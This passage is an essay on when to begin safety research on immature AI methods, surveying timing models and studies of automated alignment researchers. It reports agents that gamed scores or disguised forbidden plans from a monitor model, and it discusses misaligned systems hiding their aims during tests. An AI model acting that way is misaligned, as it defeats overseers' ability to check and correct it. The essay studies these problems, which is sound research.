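# When to Study the Safety of AI Methods That Do Not Yet Exist

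## The choice between acting early and knowing more

AI safety research studies how AI systems can cause harm and how engineers can build them so that they don't. Much of it deals with systems that people already use. Some of it deals with immature methods, which are classes of AI technique that exist as proposals or in small versions but not yet in the form that anyone expects to matter. Examples include a training scheme sketched in a paper but never run, and a program that can only find its way around a toy maze.

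A researcher who wants such a method to be safe has to decide when to start studying it. While the method is still a sketch, its inventors can easily change any part of it, but nobody can tell which parts will turn out to be dangerous or whether the method will ever be used outside the laboratory. Ten years later, the dangers may be obvious, but companies may also have built data centres around the design and sold products that depend on it. A researcher who asked for a different design would then be unlikely to persuade them.

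Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding some of its behaviour. A large language model is a neural network trained first to predict text and then to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would match people across most cognitive tasks.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge described this choice for technology in general in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and called it the dilemma of control. He argued that engineers know a great deal about the material world but little about how their inventions will affect society, so nobody can predict a technology's social effects early in its development. Once the effects show, the technology is too embedded in economic and social life to control easily. Commentators often call the early ignorance the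 information problem and the later loss of control the power problem. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) quotes Collingridge's line "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" in its defence of European AI regulation.

The power problem is partly political. The law professor Edward Parson explains in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that a widely used technology acquires constituencies with an interest in keeping it. The problem is also partly technical. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (Liebert and Schmidt, 2010) points out that technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing the others connected to it.

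The dilemma does not always hold. Parson compared it with some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and found many successes. One reason is that new technologies often cause harm through familiar mechanisms. When a new type of engine appears, for example, regulators already know how to measure its exhaust and what exhaust does to lungs. Most of the slow, bitter cases involved a newly discovered mechanism of harm in something already widespread, as when Molina and Rowland reported in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons could destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Early safety researchers may therefore need to understand only one way a technology causes harm, rather than the whole technology. It is less clear whether AI can be studied this way. Parson puts it among the "weakly defined" technologies, where one name covers many activities with different risks and where both knowledge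 and control are poor.

Collingridge wanted decisions that people could recover from if they proved wrong, rather than better forecasts. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with this part of his work. He called a decision corrigible if people can find its errors and correct them, and he called the cost of correcting them its control cost. Where nobody knows the control cost in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because a mistake then wastes less. He also advised keeping several technical options alive. Many small power plants make it easier to change course than a few enormous ones do, though they lose some economies of scale.

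The advice has its own difficulty. Liebert and Schmidt remark that if people took his criteria seriously they might stop developing new technologies altogether. (AI safety researchers use "corrigible" for something narrower: an AI agent that cooperates when people try to fix it.)

### What sets hard in an AI design, and what only a working system teaches

Lock-in occurs when a design becomes harder to change as people invest money in it, write code for it, and build skills and habits around it. According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge recognised technologies prone to lock-in by their long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found these features in nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle.

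Applying the list to AI takes some judgement, but the largest models fit it rather well. Developers train them in long, expensive runs in data centres full of specialised chips, and they tune both chips and software to the operations that the current design uses most. A rival design that needs different operations therefore starts at a disadvantage unrelated to its merits. Once a laboratory has described a training procedure that works, other groups copy it along with its settings, while developers of a safer variant have to find new settings by trial and error. Staff learn the quirks of the methods they use and would have to learn again if the methods changed. Products also make a design harder to replace. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) stresses that users grow accustomed to a technology and build social practices around it. The philosopher Seth Lazar, in *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025),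 an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes start-ups that write software on the assumption that future models will reach a certain level of performance.

These layers probably become hard to change at different rates. A developer can alter the last stage of a model's training between releases and send the result to users as a software update, but replacing the underlying architecture is a far larger undertaking. A safety finding that requires only different final training can therefore come late and still be useful, while one that requires a different kind of system has to come before the chips and training recipes are in place.

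Waiting lets researchers learn more. Lazar recalls that in mid-2022 many people thought real competence with language would require AGI. Large language models showed that it does not, and it is hard to see what argument could have settled the question beforehand. Parson notes that people who run complex systems learn about severe failures from milder ones. Some hazards also depend on what millions of users decide to do. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) cites the observation that many risks of generative AI, which produces text and images, became apparent only after wide deployment.

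### Influence, accuracy and transfer

Three quantities describe the trade-off more exactly. Influence is the chance that a safety finding changes how developers build the method. Accuracy is the chance that researchers recommend the right change, given what they know at the time. Transfer is how much of an early result still holds after the method changes.

Take some invented figures. Early researchers have an 80 per cent chance of influence and 30 per cent accuracy; late researchers have 20 per cent influence and 90 per cent accuracy. If the two chances are independent, early work leads to a right change 24 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.3) and late work 18 per cent (0.2 × 0.9). Early work seems to win. But it also leads to a wrong change 56 per cent of the time, against 2 per cent for late work. Let a right change be worth *B* and a wrong one cost *C*. Starting early is then better only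 if

0.24*B* − 0.56*C* > 0.18*B* − 0.02*C*,

which means that *C* must be less than a ninth of *B*. Influence multiplies errors as well as insights. This is also where Collingridge's remedy does its work, since a change that developers can easily undo has a small *C*.

The early figure falls further when some of the early work does not carry over to the methods that are eventually built. Even if wrong changes do no harm, early work in this example loses its lead once less than three quarters of it carries over (0.18 ÷ 0.24). One reason to expect low accuracy at the start is that people know less about a risk the further off it is, which the philosopher Toby Ord calls "nearsightedness".

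These figures leave out the harm that can happen before late work is done. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) includes such harm in a model of a related decision, when an AI developer should pause and move computing power to safety research. In the model, waiting is better only if stronger AI makes safety research more productive and knowledge from an earlier pause would have faded. Even if both conditions hold, waiting may be worse because it may give up too much protection in the earlier period.

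### What "too early" can mean

People who say it is too early to study a method's safety may be making any of three claims, and evidence against one may not refute the others.

People who call this research premature may mean that nobody can yet state the problem. Yann LeCun's comparison of AI safety with the safety of early aircraft partly makes this point. Everitt, Lea and Hutter concede much of this in *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), writing that "we can only guess at the technology, algorithms, and structure" of a future AGI. They answer that some abstract statements are still possible. For instance, an agent with almost any final goal has a reason to acquire resources. Some problems also recur across several published research agendas, such as how to give a system the right goals and how to keep it open to correction. Yet the same review reports Eric Drexler's objection that AGI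 need not be an agent with goals at all. Even a clearly stated problem may apply only to a machine that nobody ends up building, so research on it is useful only if developers adopt the method it assumes.

Or they may mean that researchers can state the problem but have nothing to test it on. A proxy experiment can help here by testing something available now (people, small models, simulations) in place of the missing system. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon, 2025) describes experiments of this kind on human behaviour. From 2016, Rahwan, Shariff, Bonnefon and others asked people how driverless cars should choose between victims in an unavoidable crash, when nobody could yet buy such a car. As citizens, participants wanted cars that save the most lives, but as customers they wanted cars that protect the passengers. One version, the Moral Machine, collected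 over 40 million decisions. Other teams had people play repeated cooperation games with software agents, which looked remote from daily life until chatbots spread, and found people less willing to cooperate with a benevolent machine than with another human.

The remaining claim is that a test is possible but its result will not carry over to the real system. According to Rahwan and colleagues, the results of an ordinary experiment describe the present and slowly go out of date, whereas results about a future technology describe a world that does not yet exist and can at best become accurate later. Participants may also misjudge how they would behave in a future they have never lived in. More data will not fix this. Researchers can learn a great deal about what people say they want from forty million answers about imaginary crashes, but not what the same people will accept when they own the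 car. Repeating the test as the technology takes shape would help. How serious the problem is depends on how much the method will change, and Lazar is fairly optimistic about AI on this point. He expects transformative systems to resemble current ones at least as much as DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model of 2025, resembles the much older GPT-2.

### Reasons to begin, and the record of those who did

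Everitt and colleagues give two reasons for studying AGI before it exists. The pragmatic reason is that an AGI nobody can control could be catastrophic, and people sensibly take precautions against even unlikely catastrophes, as a city does when it requires earthquake-safe buildings. The scientific reason is that future AGIs are theoretically interesting in their own right, and so is the question of how people could control machines more intelligent than themselves.

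The scientific reason for studying these methods early is sound, but it doesn't show that the work will have any influence. The case therefore depends mainly on the pragmatic reason, which the earthquake analogy only half supports. The analogy shows that a large danger justifies spending on precautions. But engineers know what an earthquake does to a wall, and the size of the danger doesn't show that anyone yet knows which precautions future AI methods will need.

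Speed is a better argument for starting early. Lazar recommends early work where progress is rapid, where little time separates a discovery from mass use, where outcomes could be very good or very bad, and where people have some way to influence them. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that research usually takes a long time to reach products, so the second condition may not be met. Lazar replies that PageRank, the method behind Google's search engine, took around five years to reach hundreds of millions of users, while by 2010 advances in predicting clicks could go from a conference talk to 700 million Facebook users within months. If he is right, researchers may have very little time, or none, when they know enough and can still change something.

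Lazar also acknowledges that people have been bad at predicting the effects of technology. Early writers on the internet expected it to trap citizens in filter bubbles, where they would meet only opinions like their own, but later research found something much more complicated. Shoshana Zuboff warned that targeted advertising would turn people into puppets of technology companies, but studies found modest effects, if any. When capable language models appeared, some commentators predicted that synthetic content would destroy democratic institutions by itself. This did not happen in the 2024 elections, though the systems have improved since, so that conclusion may not be final. Lazar blames technological determinism, the habit of predicting a technology's effects from its internal properties while ignoring the people and institutions around it.

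The forecasters had identified a real mechanism. Eguiluz and colleagues describe fake audio of a candidate that went viral during Slovakia's 2023 election. The forecasters' mistake was to infer the mechanism's total effect on society from the mechanism alone. Lazar proposes staying within what he calls the technological horizon, which means asking what hazards would follow if plausible extensions of present systems entered roughly the present world, without trying to predict the overall outcome.

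Lazar also gives an example of early work that he thinks succeeded. Researchers warned that careless use of machine learning in decisions would discriminate against minorities, and they proposed remedies. The harm so far has been smaller than their papers might have led readers to fear, and Lazar credits the warnings. He may be right, but the harm would also be small if the fears had been exaggerated. Some harm did occur. In 2020 a Dutch court ruled that SyRI, an automated system for detecting welfare fraud, violated human rights. The case is also an imperfect example of studying something before it exists, since *Gender Shades*, a well-known study in this literature, examined commercial products. Lazar himself says that researchers intervened in advance "or at least early".

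Failing to study a technology early may also do harm. The companies that brought genetically modified food to market in the 1990s failed to anticipate public opposition. Rahwan and colleagues attribute thirty years of mistrust to that failure, though they admit that nobody can show earlier experiments would have changed the outcome.

Anecdotes of this kind can support either side, partly because people who look ahead seldom go back to check whether they were right. It is fairer to ask the same four questions about every case. The first is what people knew at the start, which guards against judging them by hindsight. The second is whether the early work proved something, ran a proxy experiment, or only named a danger. The third is how the method changed afterwards, and whether the safety work contributed to the change. The fourth is which parts of that work were still useful once the method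 had reached the form that mattered.

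## What models of research timing recommend

The earlier comparison of early and late work can be written as a general formula and extended to a third choice. Let *b* be the benefit of a right change to a design and *h* the harm of a wrong one. With influence *i* and accuracy *q*, the expected value of acting is

*V* = *i*[*qb* − (1 − *q*)*h*].

The example below compares three choices with *b* set at 10, first with a harm of 4 and then with a harm of 10. The numbers are again hypothetical and don't come from any published model.

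| Choice | Influence | Accuracy | Value if *h* = 4 | Value if *h* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act early | 0.8 | 0.6 | 3.52 | 1.6 |
| Wait | 0.3 | 0.95 | 2.79 | 2.7 |
| Study briefly, then act | 0.7 | 0.75 | 4.55 | 3.5 |

When *h*, the harm from a mistake, is 4, acting early has an expected value of 0.8 × (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 4) = 3.52. Acting early is better than waiting if *h* is below about 6.4, and waiting is better above that. This is because raising *h* greatly reduces the value of acting early but barely reduces the value of waiting.

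A short study scores highest in both columns, though the table does not subtract the resources the study uses. It is worth doing if those resources are worth less than about 1 in the first column, or 0.8 in the second. It also has to be quick, because if the researchers' influence falls below roughly 0.54 during the study, one of the other choices would have been better.

Acting does more harm than good whenever accuracy is below *h*/(*b* + *h*), which is 29 per cent when *h* is 4 and 50 per cent when *h* is 10. Influence changes the size of the result but not its sign, so more influence increases the net harm when accuracy is below that level.

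The formula describes one group making one decision. It leaves out the people who will work on the problem later and the effect of today's work on their number. Most of the published models are about these people.

### Ord's case for postponing specific research

Toby Ord's 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, considers when to work on risks that could kill everyone or ruin humanity's long-term future. Ord imagines someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer. She may learn afterwards that AI was not the greatest risk, that she chose the wrong part of the problem, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation mattered more. She could not have foreseen this at the start, and waiting might have let her choose better. Taken alone, this nearsightedness implies that an hour of work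 is worth more the later it is done.

Four other effects favour early work. One is course setting, which means finding out whether a whole effort is heading the right way. An early correction improves every year that follows. Another is self-improvement, since someone who trains at the start of a career has more years to use the training.

Growth can have a larger effect. Money invested at a few per cent a year above inflation buys twice as much labour after two or three decades. Ord thinks an hour spent recruiting people could produce a hundred hours of later work. Recruitment slows once a movement has reached most of the people likely to join. Ord also warns that a movement that grows too fast may lose its original values or collapse.

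The last effect, serial depth, concerns work that has to happen in sequence. Builders cannot start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many of them there are, and deep research may be similar. Ord was least sure of this one, because the business examples he knew involved lead times of a couple of years at most. (It matters more to Steven Byrnes, who argues against leaving safety work to the last stage before AGI.)

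Ord concludes that people should put their early effort into course setting, skills and growth, and leave most research on specific risks until later. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, while growth or course setting might be worth ten times as much. He offers no data for these guesses, which also depend on the risk being far off. He cites a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate for a 50 per cent chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among a subgroup of leading researchers, and infers that most of the risk lay 25 to 35 years away. If the risk is closer, researchers can see the problem better and growth has less time to produce results.

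He allows some early research on specific risks, because it may show whether a risk is credible, give the subject enough academic standing to attract other researchers, or keep a movement from becoming too abstract to raise money. In each case he values the research for what it leads to. These exceptions could cover a lot of technical work, and they make his view hard to test, because supporters of almost any failed research programme can claim that it drew in the people who later succeeded.

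When a moderator of the Effective Altruism Forum revived the essay twelve years later, one reader replied that the movement was still short of talent and power, and that people and money had repeatedly moved away from good sources of growth. The comment fits Ord's advice, though it is one person's impression.

### Cotton-Barratt's two models

Ord had asked for quantitative models, and Cotton-Barratt (2015) supplied two in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. He compared doing a little extra work for the scenario where AGI arrives within 20 years with doing a little extra for the scenario where it arrives in 20 to 70 years. Work for the earlier scenario may have to assume a particular kind of AI, so that at least some cases are solved in time. It is therefore more likely to be conditional research, useful only if developers build that kind of system.

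Both models assume that if nobody knows whether a problem needs ten years of one researcher's time or ten thousand, each doubling of total effort adds roughly the same chance of solving it. The chance of success then rises with the logarithm of total effort *x*, and the gain from one more unit of effort is proportional to 1/*x*. An extra researcher-year therefore raises the chance of success a hundred times as much in a field that will receive 100 researcher-years before the deadline as in one that will receive 10,000.

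In the direct-value model, work done today has no effect on how much work other people do. Write S for the soon case and L for the later one. Then

*v*(S)/*v*(L) = *p*(S)/*p*(L) × *n*(S)/*n*(L) × *r*(L)/*r*(S),

where *v* is the value of an extra unit of work, *p* is the probability that the case occurs, *n* is how relevant today's work will be, and *r* is the total effort the problem will have received by the time someone needs the solution. Because *r* comes from the 1/*x* rule, it enters upside down: the problem that will receive less effort gets the higher value. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at his institute. The median ratio of probabilities was 0.22, today's work was 1.5 times as relevant to the soon case, and the later case would receive ten times as much effort. The result is 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 ≈ 3.3, so an extra unit of work for the soon case is about three times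 as valuable even though that case is much less likely.

In the growth model, today's work attracts more work, and total effort grows exponentially until the deadline. An intervention that raises the total by 1 per cent now leaves it 1 per cent higher at every later date. Under the logarithmic rule, a 1 per cent increase adds the same chance of success whether the total is small or large, so the date of the deadline stops mattering. What matters is how large an addition one unit makes to the work already done, *w*:

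*v*(S)/*v*(L) = *p*(S)/*p*(L) × *w*(L)/*w*(S).

The median estimate was that the later case had received three times as much work as the earlier one, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66. So after this adjustment, work for the later case is about one and a half times as valuable as work for the earlier one.

The models disagree because they make opposite assumptions about whether work done now leads to more work later. Suppose a field has received 100 researcher-years so far and will have received 10,000 by the deadline. In the direct-value model, an extra year today adds one year, or one ten-thousandth of the final total. In the growth model, it grows into a hundred extra years by the deadline, or one hundredth of the total. Cotton-Barratt thought neither assumption was realistic and chose them to err in opposite directions. Ord expects recruitment to level off, so the true effect is probably between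 the two.

The inputs varied far more than the two results suggest. Eight estimates of the probability ratio ranged from 0.17 to 1.7. The other inputs had five estimates each, ranging from 0.5 to 3 for relevance, 1.4 to 30 for future effort, and 1 to 10 for past work. Multiplying all the lowest values in the direct-value model gives about 0.12, and multiplying all the highest gives 153. Perhaps nobody held either extreme set of views, but Cotton-Barratt himself says that replacing one person's estimates with another's could reverse a definite preference for one case over the other. The median estimates support his claim that neither kind of work beats the other by several orders of magnitude better than the extreme estimates do.

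When future effort is uncertain, the expected value of an extra unit depends on the average of 1/*r*, which is larger than 1 divided by the average of *r*. A field equally likely to receive 10 researcher-years or 1,000 has an expected total of 505, but an extra year there is worth as much as in a field certain to receive about 20. Uncertainty about whether others will work on a problem is therefore a reason to work on it.

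Cotton-Barratt also suspected that people avoid work on unlikely early cases because they dislike looking silly. If someone prepares for a danger that has a 1 per cent chance of occurring, it will usually seem twenty years later that the danger was never real. His own "soon" case runs to 2035, which people who write about the subject no longer consider especially early.

### A spending plan, and the other people with money

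A funder faces a similar choice, except that unspent money earns interest. Cook and Corlouer (2022) modelled this choice for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*. They imagine one funder who controls all the money set aside for AI risk by the effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as possible with its donations and careers. Each year the funder can spend on research, spend on influence over how companies develop AGI, or save. Accumulated research and influence determine how prepared the world is when AGI arrives. The chance of success rises with preparation along an S-shaped curve, so extra preparation helps little when the world is barely prepared or almost fully prepared, and a lot in between. A computer then searches for the spending schedule that gives the highest chance of success across all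 the possible arrival dates.

Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend at least 5 per cent of their capital a year, and up to 35 per cent in some cases. Actual spending was at most 3 per cent. The highest rate applies if AGI will probably arrive by 2030 and is hard to make safe. If AGI is equally hard to make safe but the median arrival date is 2050, the best rate falls to around 5 or 6 per cent, and following it improves the chance of success by less than 2 per cent compared with spending a steady 4 per cent.

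The model represents lock-in as a rising price for influence. Cook and Corlouer guess that a dollar spent on influence in 2022 bought 60 per cent of what it bought in 2015, and that it will eventually buy only 2 per cent of the 2015 amount. Influence already bought also fades, with a half-life of 2.8 years. Research lasts longer. They guess that between 1 and 30 per cent of research on the large language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI came only in 2050, which is in effect an estimate of how much research transfers to later systems. But the rate they then use, a loss of about 3 per cent a year, would leave about 43 per cent after 28 years, which is above their own range. A faster loss would weaken the case for buying research early.

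The model has around 40 adjustable inputs. Cook, who estimated them, says he spent at least five minutes on each, and sometimes only five. Such inputs can be fragile. More than half of the wealth behind the starting capital belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed within weeks of publication. With much less money, the best plan in the model is to save until there is enough to reach the steep part of the curve.

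The assumption of a single funder is a more basic problem. One person who controls all the money can look for the best schedule, but when there are several funders, each one's best schedule depends on what the others do. If one of them pays for research early, the others may decide that the field has enough for now and hold back, so that total spending rises by less than the first funder gave. A patient funder may then do best to save, because impatient ones will cover the early years anyway. AI companies can also react, such as by doing less safety work themselves when outsiders pay for it. Funders who share a goal and talk to each other may come close to acting as one, but this becomes less plausible as governments and companies add their own money. Cook and Corlouer regard their poor treatment of outside research as the model's greatest weakness. They write that the funder's own schedule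 does not matter if outsiders do a great deal of research.

They also consider a "fire alarm", a warning that AGI will arrive after a known, short time, which lets the funder spend some of its remaining money before then. A one-year alarm that allows the funder to spend a fifth of the money improves the outcome by 56 per cent on their measure. Unexpectedly, it also raises the best rate of spending before the alarm. This part of the model needs care because users can set different rates of diminishing returns for spending before and after the alarm, and the comparison between the two then depends on the unit of money. Spending 1,000 million dollars yields 7.9 units with an exponent of 0.3 and 31.6 with an exponent of 0.5, but if the user enters the same sum as 1 billion, both exponents yield 1. The headline results assume no alarm, so this problem does not affect them.

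### Whether an early arrival gives each person more leverage

Cotton-Barratt's direct-value model supports the common argument that because few people are preparing for the case where AGI comes soon, each of them counts for more. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from the research organisation Forethought, replies that this argument leaves out too much. It compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The comparison covers only how much good a person could do in each world, which the note calls leverage, and not how likely that world is.

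The main addition is that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows is better. A world that reaches advanced AI in 2027 has had little time to prepare, and a few people may end up with extreme power. The note predicts that authoritarian governments will have more control over the technology by 2045. Two contributors estimated the value of the future after each arrival date, and both rated 2035 highest. One estimated that the future would be about 30 per cent more valuable after a 2035 arrival than after a 2027 arrival, and the other about 50 per cent. By these estimates, reducing the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 world is worth as much as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world.

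They agree less than they appear to. On their common scale, one contributor rated the 2027 future at 0.21 and the other at 0.044, about a fifth of that. Forethought says that estimates made on another day might well have ranked the short case first.

The advice differs for researchers and funders. Experienced researchers who can start today probably have more leverage if AGI comes early, because new people will not have time to train. They also have more influence now, while many of them work at or with the leading companies. That influence would shrink if AI development moved to China or was taken over by governments. Funders have more leverage around 2035, because money is hard to spend well in a hurry and the movement's resources have historically grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year. Over eight years, that growth would multiply them by two to six.

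More time also makes it more likely that a different kind of AI will be the one that matters. The note suggests that present systems may be unusually safe because they learn from human writing, whereas a system trained from scratch to win strategy games would be harder to teach human goals. For someone studying an immature method, a long wait therefore has two opposite effects. It gives the method more time to replace the current one, but also more time to change or disappear before anyone uses the research.

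### Bostrom's gain from having the real system

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when to deploy a system far more capable than people, not when to research its safety. But his answer depends on how fast he assumes safety work progresses at each stage, and that assumption bears directly on when to do the research.

Bostrom divides the time before deployment into two phases. In Phase 1 the system does not exist yet. Researchers can study its predecessors and develop theories, but they don't know which algorithms and architecture will matter, so he expects moderate progress. Phase 2 starts when developers have a system they could deploy. Researchers can then test the system, change it, and use its abilities in their own work. Bostrom calls the result a "safety windfall". He assumes very rapid progress for weeks or months, then fast progress for about a year, then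 a return to the Phase 1 pace for several years, and finally very slow progress.

Under these assumptions, the best policy is often to pause for a few months or years once the system exists. In some scenarios it is also best to hurry through Phase 1 to reach the windfall sooner. He then adds safety tests that a dangerous system is more likely to fail. The best policy is then to deploy quickly after passes and wait after failures. This resembles the short study in the opening illustration, but it takes place at the very end.

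In terms of the formula, Bostrom assumes that accuracy jumps when the system appears and that influence is still high. The first assumption is reasonable, though he supports it with general arguments, not measurements. The second requires a developer to hold back a finished product for months while competitors catch up. Bostrom notes that tests are useful only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on them, and he lists many ways a pause could go wrong. A pause of that length also leaves time only for changes to final training or monitoring, not for a new architecture. His model also assumes that progress follows a fixed schedule, so researchers who reach Phase 2 with good tools and theories get the same windfall as those who arrive with none. In practice, part of the windfall probably depends on what they did in Phase 1.

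In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to the paper on other grounds. Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now. If superintelligence would extend their remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, launching it immediately raises the number of years they can expect to live as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. Häggström objects that many people care about future generations, and that most would reject such a gamble if asked. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent first, and he complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. Bostrom says he is working out one moral perspective and leaving others for later, but Häggström replies that a researcher is still responsible for what he chooses to publish first.

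If Häggström is right, Bostrom's conclusions about deployment fail, but the claim that safety work speeds up once the system exists could still be true. Häggström's reply to Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, is a stronger objection to that claim. Amodei had said that everyone would know if extremely capable AI existed. Häggström answers that a misaligned system might understand its situation well enough to hide its aims or its intelligence. Researchers could then run many tests on the system and draw the wrong conclusions.

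### Cheap research labour from AI systems

A further reason to wait is that AI systems may do much of the later research themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine AI agents to find ways to train a strong model when only a weaker model can supply the labels. This problem resembles people supervising a machine more intelligent than they are. A score of 0 meant no improvement on the weak model, and 1 meant doing as well as a strong model trained on correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

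The result did not carry over fully. The team tried two methods on other tasks. One worked for both mathematics and programming, while the other failed on programming. When the team applied a leading method to Anthropic's production training system, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they applied it poorly. Still, this transfer problem arose within a single research project, with no change of method in between.

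Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) went further in August, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten kinds of misbehaviour that existing tests can measure, including deception, agreeing with whatever the user believes, and giving in to prompts designed to get round safety training. For each kind, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model. Each attempt was limited to about half an hour of training on one chip. The agents worked for up to 48 hours and could build on each other's results, but they were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model.

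The agents' best methods reduced all ten kinds of misbehaviour. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. When 28 safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the ten problems, the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20 per cent.

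Chen and colleagues say the contest was uneven. The humans submitted one idea and could not revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, which favours lucky scores. Even so, the agents cost far less, at about $4 an hour each, excluding the chips they train on, compared with the $150 an hour that the team paid people. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not change how well they did.

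In an early trial closer to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After about 60 hours, the unfinished Opus 4.8 scored 65 per cent on a simulated audit of the ten problems, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after full safety training. Nobody has shown that such gains persist through long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

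The monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a better score, but some had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. The reviewer was also Claude Opus 4.8, so the true figure could be higher if it shares the agents' blind spots.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute explain why such blind spots matter more for other kinds of safety research. They are concerned with tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people judge badly, such as deciding what a laboratory test implies about a much more capable system. If people train AI systems to do research by approving or rejecting their work on these tasks, the remaining errors will tend to be ones people fail to notice, even if the AI isn't sabotaging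 anything.

Combining the evidence from several tests is another such task. Suppose two tests each miss a dangerous system one time in ten. If their errors are independent, both miss it one time in a hundred. If they share a flaw, both may miss it as often as one time in ten, and a developer who assumes independence will underestimate that chance tenfold. AI researchers built from the same model and trained on the same data are likely to produce correlated errors. In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose a mistake, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that an AI developer may discover it only after deploying the system.

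Cheap later labour affects the earlier models differently, and it does not always favour waiting. In the opening illustration, it would make late work more accurate, but that alone would not make waiting the better choice. When *h* is 4, acting early is worth 3.52, while waiting with an influence of 0.3 is worth only 3 even if accuracy is perfect. Influence would also have to rise to about 0.35, which is more likely for a fix that needs half an hour of extra training than for a new architecture.

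Ord had already listed better tools among the reasons to postpone specific research, so automated researchers strengthen his case. If money can buy their labour directly, saving money and securing access to computing power in the meantime become better substitutes for building a large movement of trained people.

In Cotton-Barratt's direct-value model, the effect depends on when the cheap labour arrives. If it multiplies the total effort on the later case by ten and comes too late for the soon case, the ratio rises from 3.3 to 33. People today should then concentrate even more on the soon case, since machines will supply most of the effort on the later one. If it multiplies the effort on both cases equally, the ratio stays at 3.3, but an extra hour of human work today loses nine tenths of its value in either case. The growth model works less well because it assumes that future effort grows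 out of present effort, which stops being true once a company can rent thousands of automated researchers in an afternoon.

Cheaper labour gives a funder a reason to save some money for later, and Forethought counts it among the advantages of a later arrival. The gain is limited by diminishing returns, since Cook and Corlouer assume that doubling research spending makes research grow only 1.23 times as fast. Labour 37 times cheaper would then make research grow about three times as fast for the same money. They suggest representing AI assistants by raising the returns to research after the fire alarm, though agents that already do useful work before any alarm would fit better into the main part of the model. Bostrom already counts help from the system itself as part of the windfall. The warning from Bowkis and colleagues applies most strongly to that help, because the decision to deploy depends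 on the judgements that people are bad at checking.

The evidence so far covers failures that researchers have already defined and learned to measure. Chen and colleagues first titled their study *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the later title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized". They note that agents have no test to work against when a failure is new, or was too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. Wen and colleagues likewise expect the bottleneck to move from having ideas to designing evaluations. An immature method has few tests for its failures, so somebody has to find out how it fails before automated agents can do much about it.

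## Two precedents from physics and biology

The estimates in these models are mostly guesses. One check is to look at people who acted early against other dangers. In *Examples of early action on risks*, the research group AI Impacts looked for efforts with six features. The danger was unlike earlier problems, few respected scientists worried about it, and predicting it took complicated reasoning. The remedy would be of little use if the danger never came. People had one attempt, with little feedback on whether it was working. They began at least fifteen years before they expected the danger to arrive.

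Grace (2015) explains in *The Asilomar Conference* that the list came from a conversation with Alexander Berger of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, about why AI safety work looked unpromising to him. One item is out of date, since many leading AI researchers now say publicly that they are worried.

Few efforts have all six features, probably because each feature removes a common reason to act. Governments and funders tend to respond when experts are alarmed, when something similar has happened before, or when the remedy would be worth having anyway. When none of these is true, few people will spend money on a danger fifteen years away. If successes are rare, it may be because people seldom tried or because they tried and failed. AI Impacts notes that only repeated failure would justify pessimism about AI safety.

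One of its examples is H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, which described atomic weapons in 1914, 31 years before anyone used them. But Wells may only have wanted to write a novel, and his bombs, which burned indefinitely and left battlefields uninhabitable, were quite different from real ones. The physicist Leó Szilárd is a better example because he tried to do something about the danger.

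### Szilárd before fission

Szilárd was a Hungarian who had fled Germany when Hitler took power. In 1933 he began to wonder how to release the energy in atomic nuclei. A neutron has no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel it. If some element absorbed one neutron and gave off two, each of those could start another reaction, and the number of reactions would double at every step. After 80 doublings there would be about 10²⁴ reactions, roughly one for each atom in half a kilogram of uranium.

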